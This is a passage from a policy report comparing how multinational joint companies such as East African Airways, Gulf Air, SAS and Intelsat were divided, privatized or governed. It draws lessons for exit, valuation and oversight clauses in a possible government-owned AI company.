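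| Malaysia–Singapore Airlines, 1966–72 | The two governments, about 43% each | Domestic or international growth | Planned division into two airlines |
| Air Afrique, 1961–2002 | Eleven states with 6% each and French airlines with 34% at the founding | Head office, senior posts, unpaid bills | Two members left in the 1970s, liquidation in 2002 |
| Gulf Air, shared from 1974 to 2007 | Bahrain, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman, 25% each | Members' own competing airlines | Three members left, Bahrain kept the company |
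| Scandinavian Airlines, from 1946 | Sweden three-sevenths, Denmark and Norway two-sevenths each | No lasting split | One listed company from 2001, new owners from 2024 |

### The collapse of East African Airways

Kenya provided about two-thirds of East African Airways' initial capital. In 1970 the three governments switched to equal shares, partly to end repeated disputes over control. But the benefits stayed unequal, because the head office and main airport were in Nairobi, Kenya.

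According to The Standard's *How Kenya snatched KQ from under Uganda, Tanzania noses*, the Kenyans wanted large aircraft for the most profitable international routes. Uganda and Tanzania wanted more short internal flights and accused Kenya of caring too much about profit. Each side's position made sense for its own country, since a flight from Nairobi to London could help pay the company's bills but did little for a town in western Tanzania.

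Political connections also influenced appointments to the board and senior management. In 1971, Idi Amin took power in Uganda. Fossey-Warren points out in *Economic and Political Causes of the Collapse of the East African Community* that the committee of the three presidents, the airline's highest political authority, never met again after that year. The owners therefore had nobody to settle their disputes when Uganda and Tanzania stopped passing on the money from ticket sales. Banks refused further credit until the two countries handed it over.

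Uganda founded its own airline in May 1976. In January 1977 Kenya stopped financing the joint airline, and flights ended. The company went into liquidation in February with reported debts of $120 million.

The partners had no agreed way to divide the fleet, so they tried to get hold of the aircraft. Yesterday's Airlines' *Escape from Dar*, an article on an aviation-history site, describes how one pilot managed to refuel in Dar es Salaam while Tanzanian authorities refused fuel to three of his colleagues. Kenya Airways began with the DC-9 jet and two smaller propeller aircraft that had got out. Another DC-9, registered in Kenya, stayed behind and became one of Air Tanzania's first aircraft. Britain's export credit agency repossessed the VC10s, according to Yesterday's Airlines, so none of the owners got the long-haul jets they had argued about.

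### Seven years to a settlement

The airline belonged to the East African Community, through which the three countries also shared railways, harbours, and postal and telephone services. All of these broke up in 1977, and the governments negotiated a single settlement covering them all. They chose a Swiss diplomat, Victor Umbricht, as mediator, according to the World Bank's *Announcement of East African Community Countries Name Mediator on January 13, 1978* (1978).

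Umbricht issued two reports in 1980 and a final one in 1981. The East African Community's description of the final report mentions further fact-finding that year and several ways to divide the assets. The presidents signed an agreement on 14 May 1984, more than seven years after the airline's last flight. The agreement's text is in the Parliament of Uganda's *The East African Community Mediation Agreement Bill, 2024* (2024).

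Under the agreement, each country largely kept the assets on its territory. The mediator added up the net assets of all the services and gave Kenya 42 per cent of the total, Tanzania 32 and Uganda 26. A country that held more than its share had to pay for the excess:

| | Kenya | Tanzania | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net assets on its territory | $746.4 million | $504.8 million | $181.4 million |
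| Share of the total | $601.7 million | $458.4 million | $372.5 million |
| Difference | Pays $144.7 million | Pays $46.4 million | Receives $191.1 million |

The governments divided long-term debts in the same ratio, including about $23.5 million in loans for the airline, mostly for its jets. Kenya's part was $9.9 million, Tanzania's $7.5 million and Uganda's $6.1 million, although as equal owners of the airline they might have expected to pay $7.8 million each. The mediator's single ratio simplified the overall settlement but overrode the shares the owners had agreed on in 1970.

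The long-term lenders agreed to release the three governments from their joint guarantees and to collect from each separately. The airline's other creditors were worse off. Each had to pursue its claim in the country where the claim was registered, under that country's procedures. A supplier's chance of payment could therefore depend on which government it had approached in 1977 or 1978.

Uganda received much of its compensation in forms other than cash. Tanzania paid by cancelling Ugandan debts from other loans. Kenya was to pay in instalments until 1992, after deducting $8.7 million for debt payments it had already made on behalf of the other members. Uganda could take goods, services or property in Kenya instead of money.

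Turning the agreement into national law took even longer. Tanzania's *East African Community Mediation Agreement Act* (TanzLII) lists the railway, postal and harbour corporations but leaves out the airline. Uganda's government introduced *The East African Community Mediation Agreement Bill, 1990* (Parliament of Uganda, 1990), and in 2024 it was still asking parliament to give the settlement legal force.

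### Two planned divisions

Malaysia and Singapore took less than two years to divide the airline they had inherited from the period when Singapore was part of Malaysia. Each had raised its stake to about 43 per cent after Singapore became independent in 1965. The other shareholders included foreign airlines such as British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) and Qantas.

Singapore, which had no domestic routes, wanted a global airline, while Malaysia wanted better connections between its own towns and islands. In January 1971 the two governments recognized that their joint airline could not serve both aims, but they kept it flying while they negotiated. It closed on 30 September 1972, and two national airlines started the next day.

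Singapore Airlines received all seven Boeing 707s and five Boeing 737s, most of the international network, the headquarters and the reservation system. Malaysian Airline System took the smaller aircraft and the domestic routes. Each country thus got the equipment that suited its plans, but they quarrelled over the name. Singapore had called its new company Mercury Singapore Airlines, which would have kept the familiar initials MSA, but changed the name after Malaysia threatened to sue.

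This division was easier than the East African one because the airline had only two main owners, they wanted different parts of the business, and the company was growing. The governments also began planning the split while they were still willing to run the airline together.

Central African Airways had prepared for its division even earlier, though partly unintentionally. The federation that linked its three owners ended in 1963, but they kept the airline and set up a subsidiary for each country the following year. When the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia declared independence from Britain in 1965, joint ownership with newly independent Zambia and Malawi became politically impossible. The parent company closed at the end of 1967. By then each country had a working airline with its own name and staff, so passengers did not have to wait for governments to start new ones.

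### Members who leave one at a time

Air Afrique survived the first withdrawals by member states. Cameroon's president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, complained in 1971 that too few Cameroonians held senior posts. He also thought the head office should be in Douala, the airline's busiest African airport, rather than in Abidjan, Ivory Coast. Cameroon founded a national airline that July and left Air Afrique in September. Gabon followed in 1976. The remaining owners divided the shares again.

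Unpaid bills did more lasting damage. By early 1985 Air Afrique owed about $250 million, and its member states owed it about a fifth of that sum in unpaid contributions. Governments also booked tickets without paying for them. The airline's director-general also blamed fuel prices and competition, and admitted it had too many staff. Air Afrique recovered for a time but went into liquidation in early 2002, after the September 2001 attacks had reduced air travel everywhere.

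Gulf Air's four owners were richer, and three of them left because they could afford competing airlines of their own. Qatar Airways began flying in 1994, and Qatar withdrew from Gulf Air in 2002. Abu Dhabi created Etihad in 2003 and announced its withdrawal from Gulf Air in 2005. Oman left in 2007 to concentrate on Oman Air. Each departure increased the stakes of the owners that stayed, until Bahrain owned the whole company.

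Gulf Air's fleet and contracts stayed together when members left, which was better for customers and suppliers than the scramble in East Africa. But Bahrain was left to support an airline built for four countries. In 2010 its parliament approved 400 million dinars (more than $1 billion) for the company. A member that leaves early can avoid such costs unless the founding agreement makes it pay its share of past losses.

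### Why Scandinavian Airlines held together

Denmark, Norway and Sweden each had an airline before they combined their long-distance flights in 1946 and nearly all their operations in 1951. The three old companies, each roughly half public and half private, became the owners of the new one. Sweden, which had the largest population and economy, took three-sevenths (42.9 per cent), and Denmark and Norway took two-sevenths (28.6 per cent) each, so no country had a majority. They shared profits and losses in the same proportions.

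The benefits did not match the shares exactly, since Copenhagen became the main international airport although Sweden owned more of the company than Denmark. The Scandinavian owners stayed together with unequal shares after Gulf Air's equal owners had parted, but the ratio cannot explain everything. The Scandinavian governments had good relations and could generally pay their part of the losses. Their old airlines had also stopped flying on their own, so a country that left would have had to build a new business.

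In 2001 the three national owners merged into one company listed on the stock exchange, in which the governments together held half the shares. Any of the governments could then leave simply by selling its shares. Norway's government did so on the market in 2018, and the airline did not have to divide its aircraft.

The three-country ownership ended after the pandemic. Scandinavian Airlines sought bankruptcy protection in the United States in July 2022. When it emerged in August 2024, the American investment firm Castlelake held about 32 per cent, the Danish state 26 and Air France-KLM 20. The Swedish state and the other old shareholders lost their shareholdings. In July 2025 Air France-KLM announced a deal to raise its stake to 60.5 per cent, which would leave Denmark as the main minority owner.

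### The clauses a founder needs

The 1999 treaty that revived the East African Community lists weak political will and "the continued disproportionate sharing of benefits" among the causes of the first Community's collapse (preamble, UNCTAD copy). An exit clause cannot remove those problems, but it can limit the losses they cause and discourage members from using a crisis to seize assets.

| Subject | Possible clause |
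|---|---|
| Unprofitable services | A member that wants one pays its extra cost under a separate contract |
| Late contributions | After six months the member loses its vote, and the others may pay in its place and take over shares |
| Senior posts | The board appoints managers on merit, with no posts reserved for a nationality |
| Competing business | A member that starts one loses access to commercial secrets and votes on expansion |
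| Notice | Two years, during which the member keeps paying |
| Valuation | An independent valuer, chosen in advance, reports within a year by a method set out in the treaty |
| Debts | The member stays liable for its part of debts and losses from before it left |
| Name, licences and know-how | An annex states who keeps each of them |

The first clause would have dealt with the East African argument over routes. Tanzania could have had its internal flights by paying for them, and Kenya could not have called them a drain on the company. Such a contract would also have shown how much each government valued the service. But it would have favoured the richest member, so poorer partners might insist on a common fund for some services.

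Notice periods involve a similar compromise. A long one gives the company time to replace the departing member's money and customers. But a hostile member can do a lot of harm in two years, so it should lose access to sensitive plans as soon as it gives notice.

A valuation clause is hard to write because an airline, with its landing rights and customers, can be worth much more as a business than its aircraft would fetch. Intelsat avoided some of this difficulty by using a fixed formula of cost minus depreciation and debts. That formula would undervalue an AI developer with a successful model and overvalue one with a large stock of outdated chips. Founders could instead average two independent estimates of the company's market value and let the other members buy the departing member's shares based on that figure.

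The clause on debts has to cover costs that appear after the member has left. Eurochemic's waste still needed treatment decades after its plant closed. An AI company might face claims years later for harm done by a model it trained while the member was an owner.

### What interest from the first day would have changed

The East African agreement provided for interest at 7 per cent a year, but only from the day the governments signed it. Kenya and Tanzania therefore had nearly seven years' use of assets worth $191.1 million more than their shares, without paying Uganda for it. The $191.1 million covers the railways, harbours and other services as well as the airline, because the settlement combined them.

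Suppose that the founding treaty had contained two extra rules. Interest at the same 7 per cent would run from the date of division, and an independent valuer would have a year to report:

| | Actual settlement | With the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Amount due to Uganda | $191.1 million | $191.1 million |
| Simple interest from 30 June 1977 to 14 May 1984, if nobody had paid | None | $92 million |
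| Yearly cost of delay to Kenya and Tanzania | None | $13.4 million |
| End of an eight-year payment plan | 1992 | 1986 |

The cost of delay might have mattered more than the extra money. Kenya and Tanzania gained from every further year of talks under the actual terms. Under the alternative, each further year would have added $10.1 million to what Kenya owed and $3.2 million to what Tanzania owed, giving both a reason to settle.

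Inflation makes the actual result look worse for Uganda. The agreement converted the assets into dollars at the June 1977 exchange rate, and American consumer prices rose by about 70 per cent between then and the signing. Uganda's $191.1 million was by then worth only about $112 million in 1977 dollars. Even the $92 million in interest would not quite have made up the difference.

A clause could not have forced the governments to cooperate. Uganda and Tanzania were at war in 1978 and 1979, when no valuer could have worked normally in both countries. Enforcing the rules would have required an outside body with some power to act, such as a bank that held the airline's ticket revenue and released it only according to the treaty. The 1984 agreement gave an outsider a smaller role. The president of the World Bank would appoint the chairman of the arbitration tribunal if the governments could not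 agree on one.

### Aircraft can change hands, but knowledge stays

Each Boeing 707 that went to Singapore left Malaysia with one fewer, but knowledge could not be divided this way. The pilots and engineers trained by East African Airways took their skills to the new national airlines, and no settlement could have taken those skills back. The three governments decided not to divide their flying school at Soroti in Uganda, which continued as a joint institution under the 1984 agreement.

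An AI company would have more to lose from a departure than a jointly owned airline, because a former member could keep a copy of the model weights. Secrecy rules that outlast membership, like those in the Treaty of Almelo, deal with only part of this problem, because they do not set a price for what the departing member has learned.

A departing member might therefore have to pay the others, instead of being paid as usual. Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion and a member with a 20 per cent share decides to leave. Under an ordinary valuation clause, the others would owe it $2 billion. But if it leaves with weights and know-how that would have cost it $3 billion to develop or license, it should pay them the $1 billion difference. A member that had only used the model through the company's data centres would still be entitled to the full $2 billion.

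## Selling the company to private owners: Intelsat after its monopoly

The members of a joint company can sell it whole instead of dividing it. Intelsat's members chose this in 2001, when they moved the satellites into a private company and kept a small treaty body to oversee the company's duties to poorer countries. By then Intelsat had lost its near-monopoly on international satellite links, and several of the rules that had held its members together were making it harder to compete.

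### How the monopoly worked

The review of separate satellite systems, part of the 1971 compromise, became Intelsat's main protection from competitors. Article XIV of the agreement applied the review to private companies in member countries as well as to governments, and did not define its test of "significant economic harm". Intelsat's findings were not binding, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, made its licences for new systems conditional on a favourable finding.

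The FCC also protected Intelsat from competition from undersea cables. From 1971, its guidelines required AT&T to use satellites and cables about equally across the Atlantic, according to *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The FCC dropped the policy in 1988, partly because Intelsat no longer needed guaranteed traffic.

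The first separate systems belonged to Intelsat's own members. Indonesia launched its Palapa satellites in the 1970s and later used them to serve its neighbours, and European and Arab governments founded the regional organizations Eutelsat and Arabsat. These countries' telephone authorities had therefore invested in both Intelsat and a system that could take business from it.

Private competitors needed a change in American policy. Several companies applied to the FCC in 1983, and in November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international systems were in the national interest. He required the new companies to consult Intelsat and barred them from connecting to public telephone networks. Such connections would have exposed Intelsat's largest business to competition. In 1985 the FCC conditionally approved three applications. Each company also needed a foreign government to authorize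 its service and join the consultation with Intelsat.

One of the new companies, PanAmSat, found its first foreign partner in Peru and launched a satellite in June 1988, on the first flight of Ariane 4. By 1996 it had four satellites and nearly global coverage. Intelsat gradually accepted more competition. A State Department official told GAO that it did so under American pressure. In 1992 Intelsat decided that competitors could offer anything except basic telephone service without harming it significantly. The FCC planned to lift its last restrictions on telephone service at the start of 1997.

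By then fibre-optic cables had taken much of the telephone business. They carried calls without the half-second delay and echo of a geostationary satellite, and they reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 by 1996. COMSAT, the American signatory, put its share of the international telephone market at about 34 per cent in 1987–88 and 25 per cent in 1996. The economic-harm test did not apply to cables. It had delayed competing satellites in telephone service and pushed the new satellite companies into television and private business networks, where they did well.

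### Owners, customers and regulators at once

In the 1990s, a signatory typically invested in Intelsat, bought its capacity, resold that capacity at home and owned the ground stations. Many also decided who else could operate in their country. The FCC calculated that 71 per cent of signatories were the national authority for matters such as licensing and radio frequencies.

This combination had been useful in the 1960s because the body that paid for the satellites could also make sure its country used them. Once competitors appeared, it gave signatories a reason to keep them out. Satellite companies told GAO that some countries licensed ground stations only if they worked with Intelsat. Others charged very high fees for the small antennas that private systems used, refused connections to the telephone network or withheld frequencies.

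Competitors also complained that the consultation required them to show Intelsat their business plans. In the mid-1990s, Intelsat objected when an American company, Columbia Communications, wanted to keep using a satellite close to a position Intelsat intended to occupy. According to FCC officials, Intelsat had considered the revenue it expected from that position when judging whether the technical interference was acceptable. The FCC, suspecting that Intelsat had put its commercial interest first, let Columbia continue temporarily.

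Intelsat's legal status gave it other advantages. It paid no tax on its earnings, although signatories could owe tax at home on their shares. The United States had to forward its applications for orbital positions almost automatically, which took a day or two. Licensing the first two private American companies with international geostationary systems took more than five years on average. The FCC forwarded private applications at some point during licensing, so the delay in applying for a position was shorter than that, but it could still matter because the first applicant had the stronger claim.

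Intelsat was also immune from lawsuits. In 1989, PanAmSat's predecessors sued COMSAT under American antitrust law, alleging that it had worked with other signatories to shut out competitors. The courts held that COMSAT shared Intelsat's immunity when it acted as a signatory. PanAmSat could still sue COMSAT over its separate business as an American telecommunications carrier, but a judge dismissed that claim in September 1996 for lack of evidence.

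COMSAT denied that this was an unfair advantage and pointed to the growth of its competitors. It had a point about television, where regional broadcasters told GAO that they had a choice of suppliers. But Intelsat still dominated broadcasts between continents, and if a signatory refused a competitor a licence, the competitor could not easily have appealed to anyone else. A government that owns shares in an AI company and also licenses AI models would face the same conflict of interest. It could avoid this by giving the two jobs to separate bodies.

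### One price for everyone

Intelsat's uniform prices also became a handicap. Large customers and those with long contracts could get discounts, but Intelsat could not lower its price on a particular route to compete with a new cable.

Suppose Intelsat sells 80 circuits on a busy Atlantic route and 20 to remote countries, all at $100. A new cable then offers circuits across the Atlantic at $60, and customers stay with Intelsat only if it matches that price:

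| Intelsat's response | Income from the busy route | Income from remote countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price at $100 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Charge $60 everywhere | $4,800 | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| Charge $60 on the busy route and $100 elsewhere, which the rule forbade | $4,800 | $2,000 | $6,800 |

Under the uniform price, remote countries gained from a cable that did not reach them. Forethought gives this as one of two reasons richer members stopped supporting Intelsat. The other is that the end of the Cold War left the United States with less need to win over poorer countries with cheap communications.

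COMSAT also complained that Intelsat made decisions too slowly because it sought consensus among members with different interests. The private companies replied that Intelsat could act quickly when it wanted to. They had some support from a press report that Intelsat expected to finish contracting for a new television satellite in three months, instead of the usual six to twelve.

Changing the organization itself took much longer. In 1996 the United States proposed that Intelsat keep its basic services and move newer ones into a single private affiliate. Competitors wanted several affiliates, whose owners would have no reason to favour them. Selling all of Intelsat had too little support, because nearly all members wanted to keep some intergovernmental structure to guarantee service. The United States, with a 19 per cent share, could no longer dictate the outcome.

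### The sale, step by step

The members first tried a partial sale. In 1998 they created New Skies Satellites, a Dutch company, and gave it five satellites in orbit and one under construction. Intelsat kept 10 per cent of the shares and the signatories received the rest. New Skies therefore began with owners who also regulated its competitors, a problem GAO had foreseen in the American plan. New Skies sold shares to the public in 2000.

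In October 1999 the Assembly of member governments decided in principle to privatize the rest of Intelsat. The US Congress increased the pressure with the ORBIT Act of 17 March 2000, which set conditions for the privatization. The act required the FCC to limit Intelsat's access to the American market for newer services if the FCC found that the privatization would harm competition. It also barred the FCC from authorizing certain additional services until Intelsat had met the conditions (FCC 2003).

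The ORBIT Act probably influenced the terms and timing of privatization more than the decision to privatize, which the Assembly had made five months before the act became law. But the House of Representatives had passed an earlier bill in 1998, so Intelsat's members already knew what Congress wanted. When GAO asked satellite companies and experts about the act in 2004, most thought access to foreign markets had improved, but few credited the act. They pointed instead to world trade agreements and to the privatization of national telephone companies, many of which were Intelsat signatories.

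The Assembly approved the final plan in November 2000. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites, customer contracts and other operating assets to a new company registered in Bermuda. The members went ahead without waiting for ratification of the treaty amendments, which took effect only in November 2004.

Each signatory exchanged its investment share for the same percentage of the new company's ordinary shares. Its stake no longer changed with its use of the satellites, and it no longer had to contribute capital when the company expanded. It could sell its shares at whatever price a buyer would pay, instead of at the value set by the old formula.

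Congress had also wanted Intelsat to sell shares to the public, to reduce the influence of the former signatories. In March 2004 the company planned to do so within months, according to Satellite Today's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004). Intelsat cancelled the offering, and Congress changed the law to accept a private sale instead, provided it diluted the former signatories' ownership enough. The private sale followed in January 2005 and was worth about $30 million to the holder of 1 per cent.

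| Date | Event | Main owners afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | Transfer to the private company | Former signatories |
| January 2005 | Sale for about $3 billion, plus existing debt | Four private-equity firms |
| July 2006 | Purchase of PanAmSat for $3.2 billion | The same firms |
| February 2008 | Buyout that valued the shares at about $5 billion | The private-equity firm BC Partners |
| April 2013 | Share offering in New York | BC Partners and public investors |
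| May 2020 | Bankruptcy filing, with nearly $15 billion of debt | The same, until the reorganization |
| February 2022 | Exit from bankruptcy, with about $7 billion of debt | Former creditors |
| July 2025 | Sale for $3.1 billion | SES, a satellite company from Luxembourg |

### Debt, bankruptcy and SES

The private-equity owners financed much of their purchases with loans that Intelsat had to repay, and the PanAmSat deal added more debt. In 2019 Intelsat had roughly $1.3 billion in interest costs and $2.1 billion in revenue. It filed for bankruptcy the following year. It also needed cash to clear radio frequencies that the FCC wanted for mobile networks, for which it would receive up to $4.9 billion if it met the deadlines.

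Nearly all the debt behind this bankruptcy came after privatization, so the treaty-chartered company was not to blame. The old Intelsat could also borrow, but its capital limit and its members' duty to contribute left owners less room to load it with debt.

SES wanted Intelsat partly to compete with Starlink and other networks of low-orbit satellites. The two companies had 100 geostationary satellites between them when they applied for approval, and SES had 26 more in medium orbits. Even so, low-orbit operators' capacity "dwarfed" theirs, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) approving the takeover. SES has included Intelsat in its accounts since 17 July 2025, according to its *Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). SES had bought New Skies, the other part of the old Intelsat, in 2006, so the takeover brought the two parts back under one owner.

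### A regulator paid by the company it watches

The treaty organization survived the sale as ITSO, and now has 149 member states but no satellites. Its main tool is the Public Services Agreement of 2001, a contract that requires the company to maintain global coverage and connections between all regions, serve "lifeline" customers in countries that depend on Intelsat, and give access without discrimination. The company accepted these duties in return for the satellites and the right to use the members' orbital positions.

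Lifeline customers also had their own contracts guaranteeing them capacity at prices no higher than before privatization. All those contracts had ended by about 2022, according to ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025). The company still has a general duty to serve them, but without the price guarantee it is much harder to say what that duty requires.

ITSO depends on the company for money. The members fixed its funding for the first 12 years. After that, ITSO's head and the company's chief executive had to negotiate it "in good faith". This worked until 2019, when Intelsat refused to pay. ITSO began arbitration over the money and information that Intelsat was withholding, but the bankruptcy suspended the case. Some member states lent ITSO money to keep it running.

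ITSO's fund for such disputes held about $620,000 after its last adjustment in 2013, or 0.03 per cent of Intelsat's yearly revenue. The contract included no financial penalties for breaking the public duties, so the company risked little by letting a dispute drag on.

The loss of information damaged supervision even more. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), 24 years after the sale, ITSO admitted that it could not assess whether Intelsat had fully met its obligations that year, although ITSO was responsible for checking. This does not show that poorer countries lost service.

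The orbital positions gave ITSO's members a stronger form of protection. The members regard the positions as their "common heritage". The United States and Britain hold the registrations and license Intelsat to use them. A treaty amendment in force since January 2017 lets other operators take over positions if Intelsat goes bankrupt or stops using them, provided the new operators accept the public duties. By then, the members had lost several positions. One of the two governments asked to cancel the registration of a position over the Pacific four days before the amendment took effect, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2018).

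The duties survived the change of owner in 2025. The contract binds the company's successors, so it passed to SES automatically, and the FCC confirmed that the related conditions on Intelsat's American licences still applied. ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025) noted that Britain had not given a similar confirmation by October 2025. SES has also agreed to fund ITSO until the end of fiscal year 2028. In the *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones* (2026), ITSO's head therefore advised against seeking changes to the contract for now. SES would have to consent to any change, and ITSO did not want to strain a relationship that had only just improved.

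ITSO's caution is understandable, but it leaves the weak points in place. Another bankruptcy could be worse than the last one. American law lets a bankrupt company, with court approval, reject an "executory" contract, one under which both sides still have substantial duties. If the Public Services Agreement were rejected this way, ITSO would have little more than a claim for damages alongside other creditors. The agenda for ITSO's autumn 2026 Assembly, in its *Convening letter AP-42* (2025), included a legal analysis of whether this could happen.

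The sellers could have avoided much of this in 2001. If they had set aside 1 per cent of what the company sold for four years later, the supervisor would have had $30 million, enough to earn $1.2 million a year at 4 per cent interest. They could also have written every public duty into the operating licences, so that the company risked losing its orbital positions if it broke one or withheld information. An AI company that governments plan to sell would need both protections in place before the sale, because adding them afterwards requires the buyer's agreement.

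### Inmarsat and Eutelsat

Inmarsat and Eutelsat, two similar organizations, privatized at about the same time as Intelsat. Inmarsat, which served ships, became a private company in 1999 and has belonged to the American firm Viasat since 2023. Its treaty body, IMSO, has a narrower task than ITSO, mainly to ensure ships can send distress calls. IMSO now also supervises two other satellite providers, Iridium and BeiDou, and receives its full funding at the start of each year. Eutelsat privatized in July 2001. Its treaty body has renegotiated its public-service contract with the company seven times, which ITSO attributes to a cooperative relationship. Eutelsat has partly returned to government ownership. It merged with the low-orbit operator OneWeb in 2023, and in 2025 the French state became its largest shareholder, with nearly 30 per cent, because it wanted a European alternative to Starlink.

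### Did the form fail?

Intelsat's privatization can be read as proof that the treaty-chartered company was unworkable. Its members had protected it from competition, and when that protection weakened, they could not agree on reforms for years. Its largest investor complained that decisions were slow, and Congress had to threaten its access to the American market. On this view, private owners would have built the same network and adapted sooner.

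The other interpretation is that Intelsat had finished its work. It had connected countries that AT&T had little commercial reason to serve, and by the 1990s private firms were willing to build satellites at their own risk. ITSO describes the restructuring as a response to "regulatory and competitive pressures" and says it kept the public duties in place. Intelsat's members sold a working business and shared the proceeds, which Eurochemic's owners were never able to do.

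The second reading fits the record better, but the end was not planned. Neither the 1964 nor the 1971 agreement provided for a sale or specified when the monopoly should end. The United States opened the market in 1984, and Intelsat's members took another 16 years to approve a full privatization. The delay lost competitors business and hurt customers in countries that kept those competitors out.

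Private ownership also left the question of public duties unsettled. Competition has made satellite capacity plentiful, and low-orbit networks now reach many of the places that once depended on Intelsat, so the duties may matter less than they did in 2001. But ITSO points out that no other operator has promised to keep serving lifeline customers. If an AI company were sold in a similar way, a government that had taken a share to secure access for its people would lose its vote on prices and access. It would then have to rely on whatever the contract and licences still required.

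## Measuring whether the company form made decisions faster

The main argument for a treaty-chartered company is that it decides faster than an ordinary intergovernmental organization. The dates of the five main cases show fairly well how long each company took to get started, but they give much less evidence of how long its board or its governments spent on a single decision.

### From commitment to first service

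All figures are in months:

| Company | Commitment to signature | Signature to entry into force | Signature to first service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Eurochemic | 17 | 19 | 103 |
| Urenco | About 15 | 16 | 34–45 |
| Eurodif | About 15–22 | No treaty to ratify | About 61–78 |
| Arianespace | No clear date | 3 | 52 |

The first column depends on what counts as a commitment. For Intelsat, the commitment is the American law of August 1962, but counting from Kennedy's speech in May 1961 would give 39 months. Urenco's period starts at the end of 1968, when the three governments announced their cooperation, according to SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*. Eurochemic's starts with a weaker step in July 1956, when the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), a body of Western European governments, set up a committee to propose joint nuclear projects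 (OEEC 1959).

Eurodif had no founding treaty, so the table lists the company's creation in 1973 as the signature and the February 1972 agreement to study a plant as the commitment. European governments agreed in 1973 to build the Ariane rocket, but that did not commit them to creating a company to sell it.

Intelsat's negotiations took longer than Eurochemic's or Urenco's, partly because the United States committed itself without consulting other countries, as Forethought points out, and then had to set up COMSAT. Intelsat made up the time by skipping ratification and using a satellite that COMSAT had already ordered.

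Ratification delayed Eurochemic and Urenco by well over a year each. Eurochemic needed Belgium's approval, and the Belgian minister urged parliament to act quickly. But Van Elslande (1959), in *Wetsontwerp houdende goedkeuring van het Verdrag nopens de Oprichting*, reports that the committee on foreign affairs postponed its vote until the government had submitted a related convention on nuclear controls.

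Eurochemic's Convention could take effect once members holding 80 per cent of the capital had ratified it, and this rule saved some time. Italy and Sweden had still not ratified in the last quarter of 1959, according to the *Eurochemic Assistance Program. Progress Report for October through December 1959*, an American technical report. All the members had ratified by mid-1960, so waiting for the last of them could have delayed the company by up to 11 months.

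However, most of Eurochemic's 103 months came after the governments had finished their part. The *Eurochemic Assistance Program. Progress Report for January through June 1960* records that the company rejected one plant design, had another drawn up to fit its budget, and completed contract talks with the French firm Saint-Gobain in April 1960. That was nine months after the Convention took effect, a respectable pace for a new organization. Building the plant and getting it ready then took six years.

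Urenco's figure makes it look a little faster than it was. The figure counts from the treaty to 1973, when operations began at Almelo, according to Urenco's *The Netherlands*. The first full production plants, at Almelo and Capenhurst, were not due to reach full capacity until 1978, according to a Urenco publication held by the Laka Foundation.

### Five later decisions

The founding dates say little about how a company copes with change once it is running. The next table takes one major decision from each company and separates the time governments needed to agree from the time it took to carry the decision out:

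| Company | Decision | Months until governments agreed | Months from agreement to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | New rules on voting and management | 48 | About 72, until COMSAT's management contract ended |
| Eurochemic | First capital increase | Unknown, but Belgium had not finished by April 1965 | Unknown |
| Urenco | A plant in the United States | 18 | 215 |
| Eurodif | Replacing diffusion with centrifuges | 32 | 57 |
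| Arianespace | Replacing Ariane 5 with Ariane 6 | 24 | 115 |

At Intelsat the governments caused the delay, although their full conferences met for only about three of the 27 months of talks.

Eurochemic's first budget ran only to 1964, but the Belgian Senate did not send the bill to buy new shares to the lower house until April 1965, as the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi autorisant le Roi à souscrire des actions nouvelles* (1965) shows. The bill covered at most 12 shares, worth 600,000 units of account. Although Eurochemic had a separate capital budget, it still depended on national parliaments when it needed more money.

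Urenco's governments acted fairly quickly on the American plant. Its joint venture applied for a licence in early 1991, and the governments signed the necessary agreement in July 1992. They chose a form of agreement that needed only a simple approval procedure on the American side, according to a government letter in the records of the Dutch parliament. The joint venture then spent years in a licensing dispute over a site in Louisiana, gave up in 1998, and eventually built in New Mexico. Neither Urenco's managers nor its member governments were mainly responsible for that delay.

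In late 2003, Areva agreed to buy into Urenco's technology to replace Eurodif's plant. Clearance by the European Commission and ratification of the Treaty of Cardiff took until July 2006. The new plant began production in April 2011 (Dalton 2012, *Georges Besse Uranium Enrichment Plant Shuts Down For Good*). For Ariane 6, the 24 months are the time France and Germany spent disagreeing over the design.

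If the governments had decided instantly, the whole process would have been 8 per cent shorter for Urenco's American plant, 36 per cent shorter for the switch to centrifuges and 17 per cent shorter for Ariane 6. The rest of the time went to construction, licensing and engineering. The time governments take to decide would matter more in an industry that builds faster.

Some decisions were much faster. Sweden left Eurodif in 1974, and its 10 per cent share went to Iran in 1975, according to SIPRI. France and Iran arranged this without having to change a treaty, by creating a new company, Sofidif, which took a quarter of Eurodif. Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif and therefore 10 per cent of Eurodif.

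Eurochemic's board also decided promptly to close its plant. The company's *Activity Report 1980* (1981) dates the decision to November 1971, a month after the United Reprocessors agreement, although the plant ran for three more years.

The sale of Urenco has been far slower. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Dutch officials expected a better price if all the owners sold together, because the buyer would then get control. Each owner therefore had a reason to wait for the others, even without the governments' vetoes. More than 13 years later, the owners have not sold.

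### Separating the possible causes of speed

Intelsat's quick start has several possible explanations besides its corporate form:

| Company | Dominant member | Technology in hand | Protected market | Founding countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | United States | Yes | Yes | About 15, with the Europeans bargaining as a bloc |
| Eurochemic | None | Partly | No | 12 |
| Urenco | None | Partly, in three competing designs | Partly | 3 |
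| Eurodif | France | Yes | Partly, since the owners had to take the output | 5 |
| Arianespace | France | Yes, since the rocket first flew in December 1979 | Partly | About 10 |

We cannot measure the effect of the corporate form from these five cases, however carefully we date them, because all five were companies. The table therefore has no column for it. If we model the time to first service as a baseline plus an effect for each cause, we can move any number of months from the baseline to the "company effect" without changing the predicted time for any case.

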